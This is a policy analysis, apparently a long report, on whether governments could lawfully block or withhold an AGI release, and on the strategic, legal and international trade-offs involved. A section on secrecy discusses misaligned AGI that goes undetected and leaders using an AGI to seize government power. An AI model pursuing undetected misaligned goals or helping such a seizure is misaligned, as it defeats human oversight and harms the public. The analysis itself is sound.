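| Export controls | Possibly, but only for foreign users | Unclear, because publication may end control | Probably not |
| Emergency economic powers | Possibly, for named foreign buyers | Doubtful | Probably not |
| Defense Production Act | Could delay it by putting government orders first | Probably not | No |
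| Patent secrecy orders | No | No | Only if the company applies for a patent |
| "Born secret" rule | Only answers about nuclear weapons | Unclear, and only for nuclear weapons data | Only if it reveals nuclear weapons data |

None of these powers clearly lets the government stop an American company from releasing an AGI to other Americans.

### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment makes it especially hard for the government to forbid a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. But the Court left open the possibility that a secret could be dangerous enough to justify one.

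In 1979, federal judge Robert Warren blocked *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews, but the government sued under the born-secret rule. Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would take away some of the magazine's freedom for a while, whereas wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

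About six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article. The appeal ended without a decision, so no higher court has ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when applied to a private person's own work. The case suggests that a judge may approve a ban when officials warn of a catastrophe, but that a ban on one publisher has little value once someone else can work out the secret.

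*Bernstein v. United States* is a closer comparison because it involved software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s, and officials told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 two of three appeal judges ruled in his favour. They held that source code can be speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas. They also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and didn't ensure a prompt decision or a proper review in court. The June letter to Anthropic had some of the same faults, since it set no public standard for granting a licence.

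But the ruling isn't a binding precedent. The full appeals court withdrew it when it agreed to rehear the case, and the case ended without settling the question after the government relaxed its encryption rules in 2000. The panel had also limited its reasoning to source code, which people can read. In 2001, another appeals court ruled in a case about software that unlocks DVDs. It held that a program is partly speech and partly a working tool, and that the government has more freedom to regulate what the tool does than to regulate the speech.

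These cases would protect some forms of release better than others. A scientific paper describing how to build an AGI is ordinary speech, and the government would struggle to suppress it. Weights are harder to classify because no human can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, as a cryptographer can by reading source code, but researchers do study published weights and share their findings. A company that only sells access to an AGI has a weaker claim to be publishing, although its customers might argue that they have a right to receive its answers.

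Courts also tend to defer more to the government when Congress has written a clear law that doesn't target particular opinions. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a statute that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, accepting national-security concerns about Americans' data. A statute on dangerous AI models, with published standards and a right of appeal, would therefore probably be easier to defend in court than a secret letter from the Commerce Department.

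### Acting after the launch

In June, the government sent its letter about a day after Amazon's warning, and Anthropic cut off access the same evening. At that speed, officials who learned of an AGI 13 days before its public launch would have enough time to send a similar letter. But officials could not use the June letter to restrict only the users or abilities that worried them. To keep a possible attacker from using Fable 5 for hacking, the government cut off all its users, whatever they were using it for.

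Fable 5 had also been on public sale for more than three days. Anthropic has linked 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese laboratories. A rival with that many accounts, each asking 100 questions a day, could have collected about 7.2 million answers in three days, nine times as many as DeepSeek used to train its medium-sized model on R1. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and Anthropic might well have noticed. But the order would have come too late to recover any answers already collected.

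Recalling weights is even harder. "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes", the reporter Tony Peng says in a Tech Policy Press commentary, though the commentary still argues that the government must find some way to restrict dangerous open models. Officials faced a similar problem with much smaller files in 2013, when an American group called Defense Distributed posted plans for a 3D-printed pistol. Within days, the State Department ordered the group to take them down, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times and were sharing them on other sites.

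The government could write more precise measures if it prepared them before the next emergency. As a modest step, Commerce could use an existing category for items that its control list doesn't yet cover, and publish the technical features that would put a model in it. Companies would then know in advance which systems worried officials. The controls would still restrict only foreigners' access, and the doubts about remote access would remain.

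Rasser wants Congress to create a permanent AI security review agency with emergency powers written for the purpose. The agency would apply the same process to every developer, choose remedies proportionate to the danger, and eventually accept allied countries' reviews. For example, it might make a company switch off one ability, or limit a model to vetted users for 30 days while testers checked a reported flaw. Anthropic had said it favoured a power of this kind. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block models found "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks", with protection against political favouritism.

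Critics would expect the companies or the president to take control of such an agency. Rasser replies that this already happened in the June shutdown, because one company's unverified claim led the government to withdraw another company's product. He calls for safeguards against capture and enough money and staff to make the agency's judgements credible. Even a well-run agency might find nothing wrong with an AGI that was secure, obedient and ready for sale. Congress would have to decide whether the agency could delay such a system only because a rival state would benefit from it.

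## What would it cost to keep AGI from the public, and what are the alternatives?

A government would struggle to stop a launch mainly because a private company owns the model. If the government ran the project itself, no company would have an AGI to launch, and officials could classify the system. This would be the surest way to prevent a premature release, and probably the most expensive.

### A single project under state control

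Aschenbrenner both proposes and predicts a government AGI project. In *Situational Awareness*, he expects the US government to have some form of it by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred leading researchers working at a secure site. The companies might keep their names and shareholders but serve the security agencies much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, he argues that a shocking demonstration or a serious attack would get the agencies' attention, and the president would then consider anything from "locking down the labs to outright nationalization". Companies could presumably keep selling older models, but the AGI would belong to the project.

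The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the most official proposal. Its 2024 report urged a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top military priority for their supplies. The proposal is mostly about speed, and companies could still sell the AGI they built unless the government wrote a ban on sales into the contracts.

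*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, examines what such a project would need in practice. It draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 people, including former special forces operators, intelligence staff and employees of the leading laboratories. The Harrises think the project would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start, which might draw a gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It would also need spies to disrupt similar projects abroad and a way to test whether anyone can control the AI. They leave open whether the state should nationalise the laboratories or hire them. The public would get the technology only later, through what they call an economic "offramp".

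Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea and asks how to make one less dangerous. Her report explains how the government could end private work on AGI without formally taking over any company. The government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much of the country's computing power for the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She notes that people dispute whether the Act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

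Her design has seven safety features, based partly on interviews with specialists. Technical staff would have to report dangerous abilities, and either they or the leadership could call an emergency pause. Congress would give an expert board the power to block the training of new models. Auditors would look for risks, and a geopolitics division would follow foreign programmes and plan responses to theft, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power. Another team would develop ways to verify an international agreement. The project would also limit how much AI research it handed to AI.

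Anthropic alone has agreed to buy up to about $80 billion of computing a year, which it expects to pay for with money from customers. If the government stopped it from selling its best models, taxpayers would have to supply much of that money. The US government spends roughly a trillion dollars a year on defence and could afford this, but Congress would have to approve the spending every year for a system that most voters couldn't use.

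### Guarding a model that nobody can buy

Rivals may be more tempted to steal a withheld AGI than a released one, because they have no other way to use it. Gladstone AI says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, and concludes, "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." It also warns that many data-centre components come from China and most advanced chips from Taiwan, and that moving the factories would take years. If a single project held all the country's best methods, a thief would need to get into only one organisation.

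Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and some of it is redacted. Chinese models were also still four to seven months behind in 2026, which is odd if China could take whatever it wanted. Perhaps the thefts were incomplete, or China lacked the chips to use what it stole, or it kept the best stolen models secret.

A simple calculation shows how much security matters. Take the earlier example, in which a rival needs six months to match a withheld AGI and four months to match one that the public can use through hosted access. Suppose also that the rival has a fixed chance *h* each month of stealing the weights. The expected number of full months before the rival has an equal system is:

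(1 − *h*) + (1 − *h*)² + … + (1 − *h*)ᵀ

Here *T* is six for the withheld model and four for the hosted one.

| Chance of theft each month | Months if withheld | Months with public hosted access | Gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 percent | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 percent | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

If security is poor, a government gains almost nothing by taking AGI off the market. It would gain more by cutting the chance of theft from 30 to 10 percent and letting the company sell the model.

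Supporters of a state project reply that only a government can protect a model from another government. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that companies may need government help to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights. This is a good argument for helping companies with security but a weaker one for a state project, because intelligence agencies could vet staff and test defences at a company that still sold its products.

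### The threat of sabotage

A rival that can't steal the system might try to wreck it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, called this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

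In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford traces the reasoning to the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. If so, a state can't safely let a rival be the only one to have it. It therefore watches the rival's projects and disables any that look like a bid for dominance. It might begin by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, attack the data centres. Each state knows that the other would do this, so neither bids for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also propose measures to keep the threats under control, such as setting up communication channels and building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

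The theory is about superintelligence, but a rival might not wait to find out whether a secret AGI project had reached it. In RAND's interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre accepts that a Manhattan-style project makes sense for a country concerned only with its lead, but warns that it might make China race too and add to global instability. Gladstone AI wants its proposed project to disrupt foreign ones from the start, which would give the targets a reason to retaliate.

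Formal models give some support to this worry. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first treats the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma played once. Both countries choose sabotage, even though their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. That result depends on the assumed payoffs, and real governments would interact more than once.

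The main practical objection is that nobody can see a rival's progress well enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a rival's chips, computing power and data centres may be poor guides to its progress, because better algorithms and more efficient use of data could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, which the company credited partly to better algorithms, surprised senior American officials. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it, and the work may be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying can also cause alarm, because an agent monitoring a project looks much like one stealing from it.

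A state could attack a harmless AI project after mistaking it for a bid for dominance. Suppose it watches 20 large AI projects abroad, one of which is a real bid for dominance. If its analysts have an 80 percent chance of recognising the real one and a 10 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of the other 19, they can expect 0.8 correct warnings and 1.9 false ones. Only about 30 percent of their warnings would be correct.

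A fearful government might attack anyway. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *L* the loss if the rival succeeds, and *W* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. If sabotage always works, attacking is better when:

*pL* > *W*

If *L* is 100 and *W* is 20, the government attacks whenever *p* is above 20 percent, so even a warning that is probably false can trigger an attack. If the rival credibly promised to share the system's benefits and this lowered *L* to 50, the government would attack only if *p* were above 40 percent. Hoarding AGI raises *L*, which makes an attack more likely even if the hoarder has no hostile plans.

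In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, doubts that the threats would be believable. He argues that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack, so the threat gives each side a reason to hurry. He expects "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's laboratories with near paranoia.

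*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers such critics by repeating that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its AI lead into a permanent advantage. If that is right, the poor intelligence the critics describe makes the situation worse for a state that keeps AGI to itself, because the threat of sabotage may fail to deter anyone and still lead to an attack.

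Supporters of a state project can reply that China is already racing, so one more reason to race changes little. Kokotajlo also expects rivals to go about as fast as they can. But a government that is racing hard may still want to avoid war, and this reply doesn't address the extra danger of making the project exclusive.

### Power in a few hands

If only a few people have AGI, they may have more power than anyone has had before. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo expects the company's leaders and some members of the president's staff to make all the important decisions. They could tell the system to help them take over the government. He thinks even well-meaning people might cling to power, for instance because they feared a trial for earlier reckless decisions. He used to believe the solution was for good people to get AGI first, but he has changed his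 mind.

*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. The paper argues that the race makes war and loss of control more likely, and that it could weaken the liberal democracy a country was racing to protect, even if that country won.

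A public release weakens this kind of power because opposition parties, courts, journalists and ordinary firms get the same system as the president. It doesn't remove that power, because the developer still has the newest version and far more computing capacity than any customer. If it hosts the system, it can also close customers' accounts.

*America's Superintelligence Project* acknowledges the danger and asks for controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the AGI unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is an awkward model, because an American president can order a strike without anyone else's consent, and the chain mainly ensures that the order is genuine and that officers carry it out. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be a better check, since Congress would give it its own authority. However, its members would need help from outside the project to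 enforce a decision against a president who controlled the AGI.

### Secrecy and the loss of outside scrutiny

An AI system is aligned if it reliably has the goals and limits its makers intended. Kokotajlo expects a secret project to leave only a few dozen people to judge whether its AGI is aligned, because the White House would hesitate to consult outsiders for fear of leaks. He thinks the most likely result is an AGI that isn't aligned, run by a small group who believe that it is. He compares this with the first atomic test, which physicists worried might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it was safe, but nobody has laws as reliable as those of physics for predicting what goals an AI will have.

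Supporters could answer that scrutiny can take place inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent in which a representative argues a worried researcher's case, so the researcher can stay anonymous and the project has to settle the complaint. Urgent warnings would travel through a system modelled on CRITIC, which American intelligence has used for emergencies since 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. These measures would help warnings reach decision-makers, but someone inside the project must first notice the problem, and everyone there has the same employer and works under the same assumptions.

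Kokotajlo suggests a compromise in which the developer keeps the weights private but publishes its best internal test scores and its argument that the system is safe. It would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model still in use within the company. He estimates that this would multiply the brainpower devoted to checking the system by a factor of ten to a thousand. Rivals would learn things too, but he thinks people exaggerate that drawback because spies would find out most of it anyway.

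He may be underestimating how much rivals could learn from this access. Ten thousand accounts is more than 40 percent of the 24,000 that Anthropic linked to Chinese laboratories, and a rival that recruited a few of the researchers could start collecting answers. The December 2026 cryptography announcement also showed that outsiders can learn a good deal just from knowing that a discovery exists. Still, giving access to monitored researchers would reveal far less than a public launch.

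### What defenders, scientists and firms would miss

While AGI stays secret, hospitals can't use it to find holes in their software, and scientists can't use it to design experiments. The economic loss could be large. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so if wide use of AGI would have raised output by an average of 1 percent over six months, withholding it for that long would cost about $150 billion. The loss in the first six months would probably be smaller, because most organisations adopt new technology slowly.

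The loss to defenders is more closely tied to the national lead. A rival that is six months behind will have its own AGI in six months, whatever the home state does. If the home state keeps its system secret, its power companies and banks won't know to use that time to prepare, and they will face the rival's AGI with the same defences they had before.

Gladstone AI responds by proposing an offramp, which is a reasonable aim but would itself be a release. Someone would still have to decide when release was no longer premature, and they might be tempted to wait forever, because an official is more likely to be blamed for a leak than for a medicine that nobody discovered.

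Some delay may be worth its cost, however. New systems cause accidents, and a government that had tested an AGI for a few months might prevent some of the expensive ones. A different approach to the whole problem focuses on how much of the benefit remains after losses from accidents.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to survive the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first. They borrow the term "rideout" from nuclear planning, where it meant the ability to absorb an attack without having to respond at once. In the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack would destroy their weapons on the ground, so in a crisis each had a reason to fire first. By the late 1960s, enough weapons on each side could survive a first strike that leaders could wait before responding. Frelinger says in RAND's podcast about the strategy, *AGI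 Rideout* (2026), that "time is an asset" and that the system had become more forgiving of mistakes.

In the AI version of the strategy, the United States would mainly make its AI industry harder to knock out and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared. Mueller compares the race to shooting rapids, where much of the task is to keep the boat upright and nobody fully controls its speed. Under this strategy, which doesn't try to slow AI down, a premature release would be one more shock to absorb, and the government would have less reason to stop it by force.

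Mazarr gives some of the practical detail in his own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would improve its intelligence about the other and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, for instance by dispersing and hiding data centres, hardening infrastructure against cyberattack and preparing people for disruption. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

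Both proposals assume that AGI will arrive unevenly and over a fairly long period. Mazarr expects a thousand small steps, with years between a scientific discovery and a usable weapon. But if AI speeds up AI research as sharply as the dominance doctrine assumes, a leader could invent new weapons faster than others could defend against them. The nuclear comparison is also incomplete, because missile submarines gave each side a known way to survive a first strike, and nobody has identified an equivalent for AI. Existing nuclear weapons might serve that purpose, provided that AGI didn't find a way to locate the submarines.

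The promises not to attack would have to be verifiable. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to study when two rivals can keep an agreement to slow down. A state that doesn't know what its own AI companies are doing can't show a rival that it is complying. The report therefore recommends domestic registers of computing power, audits and incident reporting, along with technology that can demonstrate compliance without exposing secrets. Verification works less well as AGI seems closer, because little time remains to punish cheating. Good domestic oversight would also make a government more likely to learn about an AGI before its release.

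### Resilience as a way to win

RAND (2026) proposes making resilience, the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover, the central goal of AI policy. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Brian Jackson (2026) goes further and argues that resilience could decide which country comes out ahead. He starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when the parts of a system interact in complicated ways and leave little slack, some accidents are inevitable however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects such accidents to be inevitable, too, when AI agents are connected to power grids, banks and supply chains.

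What counts for a country is therefore the net benefit, meaning the gains from AI minus the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. An invented example shows how a follower could win. Country A gets AGI first. It gains 100 a year and loses 40 of that to things going wrong. Country B gets AGI six months later, gains the same 100 but loses only 20. After *t* years, the totals are:

A: 60*t*

B: 80(*t* − 0.5)

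B catches up with A after two years and is ahead from then on. In this example, A would have done better to work on preventing accidents than on protecting a six-month lead.

The example assumes yearly gains stay the same. If an early lead in AI made the next year's gains larger, as in Sytsma's simulations with a positive *k*, A might stay ahead despite its accidents. Jackson accepts that the size of the risk is uncertain and considers several possible futures. He thinks resilience matters more in the worse futures, where one firm's accident spreads to many others, but that it protects some of the gains even in the good ones.

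His argument implies that whether a release is premature depends partly on how well a country has protected its infrastructure, since better protection could allow it to release AGI safely at an earlier date. Much of the work would fall to local governments and individual firms rather than AI companies, and he draws on civil defence and on preparations against terrorism after 2001. These measures would be useful whether the AGI came from an American company or a foreign one.

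### Letting defenders go first

A restricted release is a middle course between withholding the system and releasing it to everyone. The developer first gives it to the people who protect important software and infrastructure, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing, so that they can use the lead while it lasts. The developer opens the system to others once these defenders have had time to act. A restricted release also earns the developer some money and shows how the system fails in outside use.

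More groups would need early access to an AGI than to a model that is mainly good at hacking, including biologists who prepare for epidemics, economists who plan for job losses, and allied governments. Each added group would make the system harder to guard and improve the rival's chances of obtaining its answers. Whoever chose the groups would also have considerable power, since a bank that gets AGI six months before its competitors may never lose that advantage. Published criteria and a fixed end date would reduce that power, but the date might arrive before the defenders had finished their work.

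### The options compared

A government could combine rideout and resilience with any of the release policies, since neither is a release policy itself. The table pairs them with public hosted access, where they would be needed most. Its entries are judgements based on the arguments above.

| Option | Lead preserved | Risk of conflict | Concentration of power | Benefits forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
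| Secret state project | Most, if security is very good | Highest, because rivals fear the worst and see little | Highest | Nearly all civilian benefits until an offramp |
| Withheld from sale but open to outside researchers | Slightly less, because rivals learn what exists | High, though rivals have less to guess about | High, but under scrutiny | Most commercial benefits |
| Restricted release to defenders first | A large part for some months | Moderate | Moderate, depending on who picks the users | Most commercial benefits for a limited time |
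| Public hosted access with Rideout and resilience | Least in model quality, perhaps more in use | Lowest, if the defences work | Lower, though the developer keeps the weights | Few |

A secret state project is the best choice only under demanding conditions. AGI would have to bring a decisive advantage within months, the project would have to keep out foreign spies, and its leaders would have to be competent and trustworthy. If AGI's effects came more slowly, the country would have accepted a greater risk of conflict and given up large benefits to protect a lead that mattered little.

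Nobody knows which of these worlds we are in. In *Maintaining Freedom of Action*, a RAND video from December 2026, Chessen (2026) compares seven types of strategy, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and finds that each depends on unsettled assumptions. He warns that committing too early or too late closes off options. By that standard, a restricted release looks better than the alternatives at either end of the table, because the developer can widen it in a week if the system proves manageable, or hand the system over to the state if it proves to be a weapon. A government can't take back answers that a rival has already collected from a public model, and would probably find it very hard to dissolve a secret project whose leaders had become used to having AGI to themselves.

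## Could one country's controls hold if developers abroad release?

A government that stops its own companies from releasing AGI can preserve exclusive use only until a foreign developer builds an equal system. If that developer is Chinese, the American lead over China ends then, whether or not the developer releases its system. If it does, others get the system too, including American firms that can't buy the one built at home.

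Suppose an American company finishes an AGI in January and the government keeps it off the market for a year. In July, a Chinese laboratory builds an equal system and publishes the weights. American hospitals could then run the Chinese AGI but not the American one. For the last six months, the ban would protect no lead over China but would still stop the American company from selling its AGI. The best Chinese models were four to seven months behind in 2026, so a long ban could easily outlast the American lead. Chinese laboratories might take longer to match an AGI kept off the market, though, because they were able to use American models when they were that close behind.

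### Who publishes weights abroad

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. Their developers include DeepSeek, the start-ups Moonshot AI and Z.ai, the phone maker Xiaomi and the online retailer Alibaba. The best-known European developer is Mistral, in France, but it had recently lost a lot of ground, according to a July 2026 column in Business Standard.

The ChinaTalk newsletter article *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) calls openness China's "secret sauce". Chinese companies gave up revenue by publishing their weights and designs, but won trust, brand recognition and users around the world. Some American companies have chosen Chinese models to save money, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

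A shortage of computing power may keep these developers from reaching AGI soon. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Chinese laboratories partly make up for the shortage with mixture-of-experts models, which have a huge number of parameters but use only a small fraction of them for any one task. If AGI needs far more training than these runs provided, China could fall further behind than the lag in 2026 suggests.

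### Why a country that is behind has more reason to publish

A government deciding whether to allow publication can compare four quantities:

- *R* is what the country gains from publishing, such as foreign users, goodwill and lower revenue for its rivals' companies.
- *m* is the number of months by which the country leads its nearest rival.
- *v* is the value of each of those months.
- *D* is the harm that other people could do to the country with the published model.

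If publication gives away the whole lead, it is better than withholding when:

*R* > *mv* + *D*

A country that is behind has no lead to give away, so *m* is zero. With the invented values *R* = 30, *v* = 10 and *D* = 10, this country should publish, because 30 is greater than 10. A country five months ahead should not, because the right side is then 60.

The balance can also change for the country that is behind. A model that can break into American networks can probably break into Chinese ones, so *D* rises as models improve. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told The News International that China would have to face the fact that some of its models will become dangerous. Once *D* exceeds *R*, even a government with no lead to protect has a reason to stop publication.

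### China's draft export rules

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent the past month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's top AI models. The report, published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), cited three people familiar with the talks. The talks covered open and closed models, and any limits might apply only to future ones. Officials feared that the United States would use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests.

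Two weeks later the Financial Times reported that the ministry had asked companies about letting foreigners download their weights, according to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026). Chinese legal experts had already proposed a stricter system in May, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools, a security review for more advanced ones, and a ban on public release or on foreign use for the most sensitive frontier models.

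The government published its own draft on 16 October. It would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. A company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

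No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first test, but ChinaTalk lists four that meet the second, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Developers could keep their models just under two trillion parameters. Alibaba would have to scale back its plans sharply to do so, since it said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

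The ranking test might miss a new AGI. The law firm Akin's briefing *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the test uses a model's rank at the time of export, and a model that nobody outside the company has tested has no public rank. The AGI could still need a licence because of its size or the computing used to train it. The draft's separate entries for some AI agents and for models trained on sensitive Chinese data might also cover it.

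The table shows how the draft would treat different ways of supplying a restricted model to foreigners.

| Way of supplying the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | No licence needed |
| Weights that are already public | No licence needed |
| Publishing new weights | Licence needed, but approval may be automatic |
| Running the model on servers abroad | Licence needed, but approval may be automatic if the Chinese provider owns the servers |
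| Selling or licensing the weights to a foreign company | Licence needed |

The American order of June 2026 did almost the opposite. It stopped foreigners from using two hosted models, but no published American rule now lists model weights. Under the Chinese draft, Americans could still open an account with a Chinese AGI and train their own models on its answers.

The draft might not stop an open-weight release either. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, says the easier procedures amount to "immediate approval upon filing". But a developer would at least have to file first, so Chinese officials would hear of a planned open-weight release in advance, while American officials still depend on companies to volunteer the information.

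The final rules could be stricter or looser than the proposal. The public consultation ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, warns that the easier treatment of open-source releases won't take effect until the government issues the final catalogue. Since models that are already public will stay exempt, ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to rush out large models before then.

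The ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. The Business Standard column finds this fairly plausible, because China has used cheap models to extend its economic power and would be giving some of that up. But the same draft restricts solar and biotechnology, where China also has a growing edge, and that looks more like protecting a lead. Both motives would produce much the same rules, so the draft doesn't show which matters more.

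Some Chinese companies are already limiting what they release. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before release. Alibaba may have wanted to charge for its best product. Whatever the companies' reasons, the Chinese state can still use these models, so Chinese restrictions would protect American companies from competition from free models but do little to preserve the American lead over China.

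### What allies lose when a supplier shuts them out

When Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that depending on a foreign-controlled model is itself a security risk, because a country may come to need the model to defend its power grid or hospitals. They say the danger is mostly in the future. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched software, that organisations can fix without a frontier model.

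Most countries can't remove the exposure by building their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If such a model costs $1 billion to train today, one at the leading edge in three years would cost between $8 billion and $43 billion at that rate. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own computers, share facilities with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve.

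An open-weight model is a good reserve because no vendor can switch it off, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out. But its developer can decline to publish the next version. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes this problem for Indian businesses that build on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A company that turned to Chinese models because of the June order would have had new doubts about its supply by October.

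It isn't clear that restrictions drive many allies to other suppliers. The switching journalists have described seems to have more to do with price. Fable 5 was back after 19 days, and a customer who lost access for that long might sensibly add a second supplier but keep the first.

A ban on AGI that lasted for months would put much more strain on allies. If China then published an equally capable system, an ally that refused to use it would fall behind countries that did. American companies might never win back customers who switched to the Chinese system. The United States could avoid much of this by giving allied governments and selected firms the same early access as American ones, though each additional government with access would make a leak more likely.

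### When two governments might both hold back

The United States and China could agree to keep AGI from the public until both had prepared for it. Philip Root's game-theory paper for RAND suggests when this might work. The simplest version of his model, a prisoner's dilemma, ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds decisive weapons, repeated play and the option of striking first. Each makes the competition worse, even repeated play, which often helps cooperation because players can punish cheating. The outlook improves when he includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse of AGI and its spread to others. These could give both a reason to cooperate on preventing that spread.

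A simple game with invented payoffs shows how two governments that face the same danger from AGI could still both allow its release. Each government decides whether to let its companies release AGI. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both allow release. If only one allows release, it gets 5, because its companies win the foreign customers, and the other gets 1. Each government therefore does better by allowing release, whatever the other does.

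Now suppose that any release lowers each country's payoff by 2, because criminals and terrorists can use the system too. The table shows one country's payoffs after that reduction.

| This country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other releases |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back | 4 | −1 |
| Releasing | 3 | 0 |

Each country now prefers to hold back, but only if the other does. Let *t* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then better when:

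4*t* − (1 − *t*) > 3*t*

This is true when *t* is above 50 percent. If the shared cost rises from 2 to 3, *t* only has to be above one third. Governments therefore need less trust in each other when both see a greater danger.

Real payoffs would be less equal. The country that is behind has more to gain from publishing, so it might ask for something in return for holding back, such as access to better chips. The country that is ahead might refuse, since those chips would help its rival catch up.

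### What inspectors would have to check

It would be easy to see that a country had broken an agreement on release, because anyone could use the model. But nobody can recall published weights, so each government would need evidence beforehand. Inspectors would have to check at least these things:

- which models have reached the agreed level of ability
- where the copies of their weights are, and how well the companies guard them
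- whether any company plans to open a model to the public or publish it
- whether officials can stop a company that decides to go ahead

Weight security matters because a government could let a company publish its model's weights and then call it a leak. The two countries would also need a common test for AGI, and developers and researchers don't agree on one even within the United States. A test of particular abilities would be easier to negotiate, but inspectors who ran it would learn a lot about the other country's best models.

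An agreement between two countries to restrict release would be less demanding than one to restrict development, since each could keep building more powerful systems. But it would leave both with secret AGI projects, and fear of what those projects might produce could lead to sabotage. The agreement also wouldn't bind developers in other countries, such as France or India. It would probably still hold for a while, because few other countries have enough computing power to train AGI.

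### What the US-China dialogue has produced

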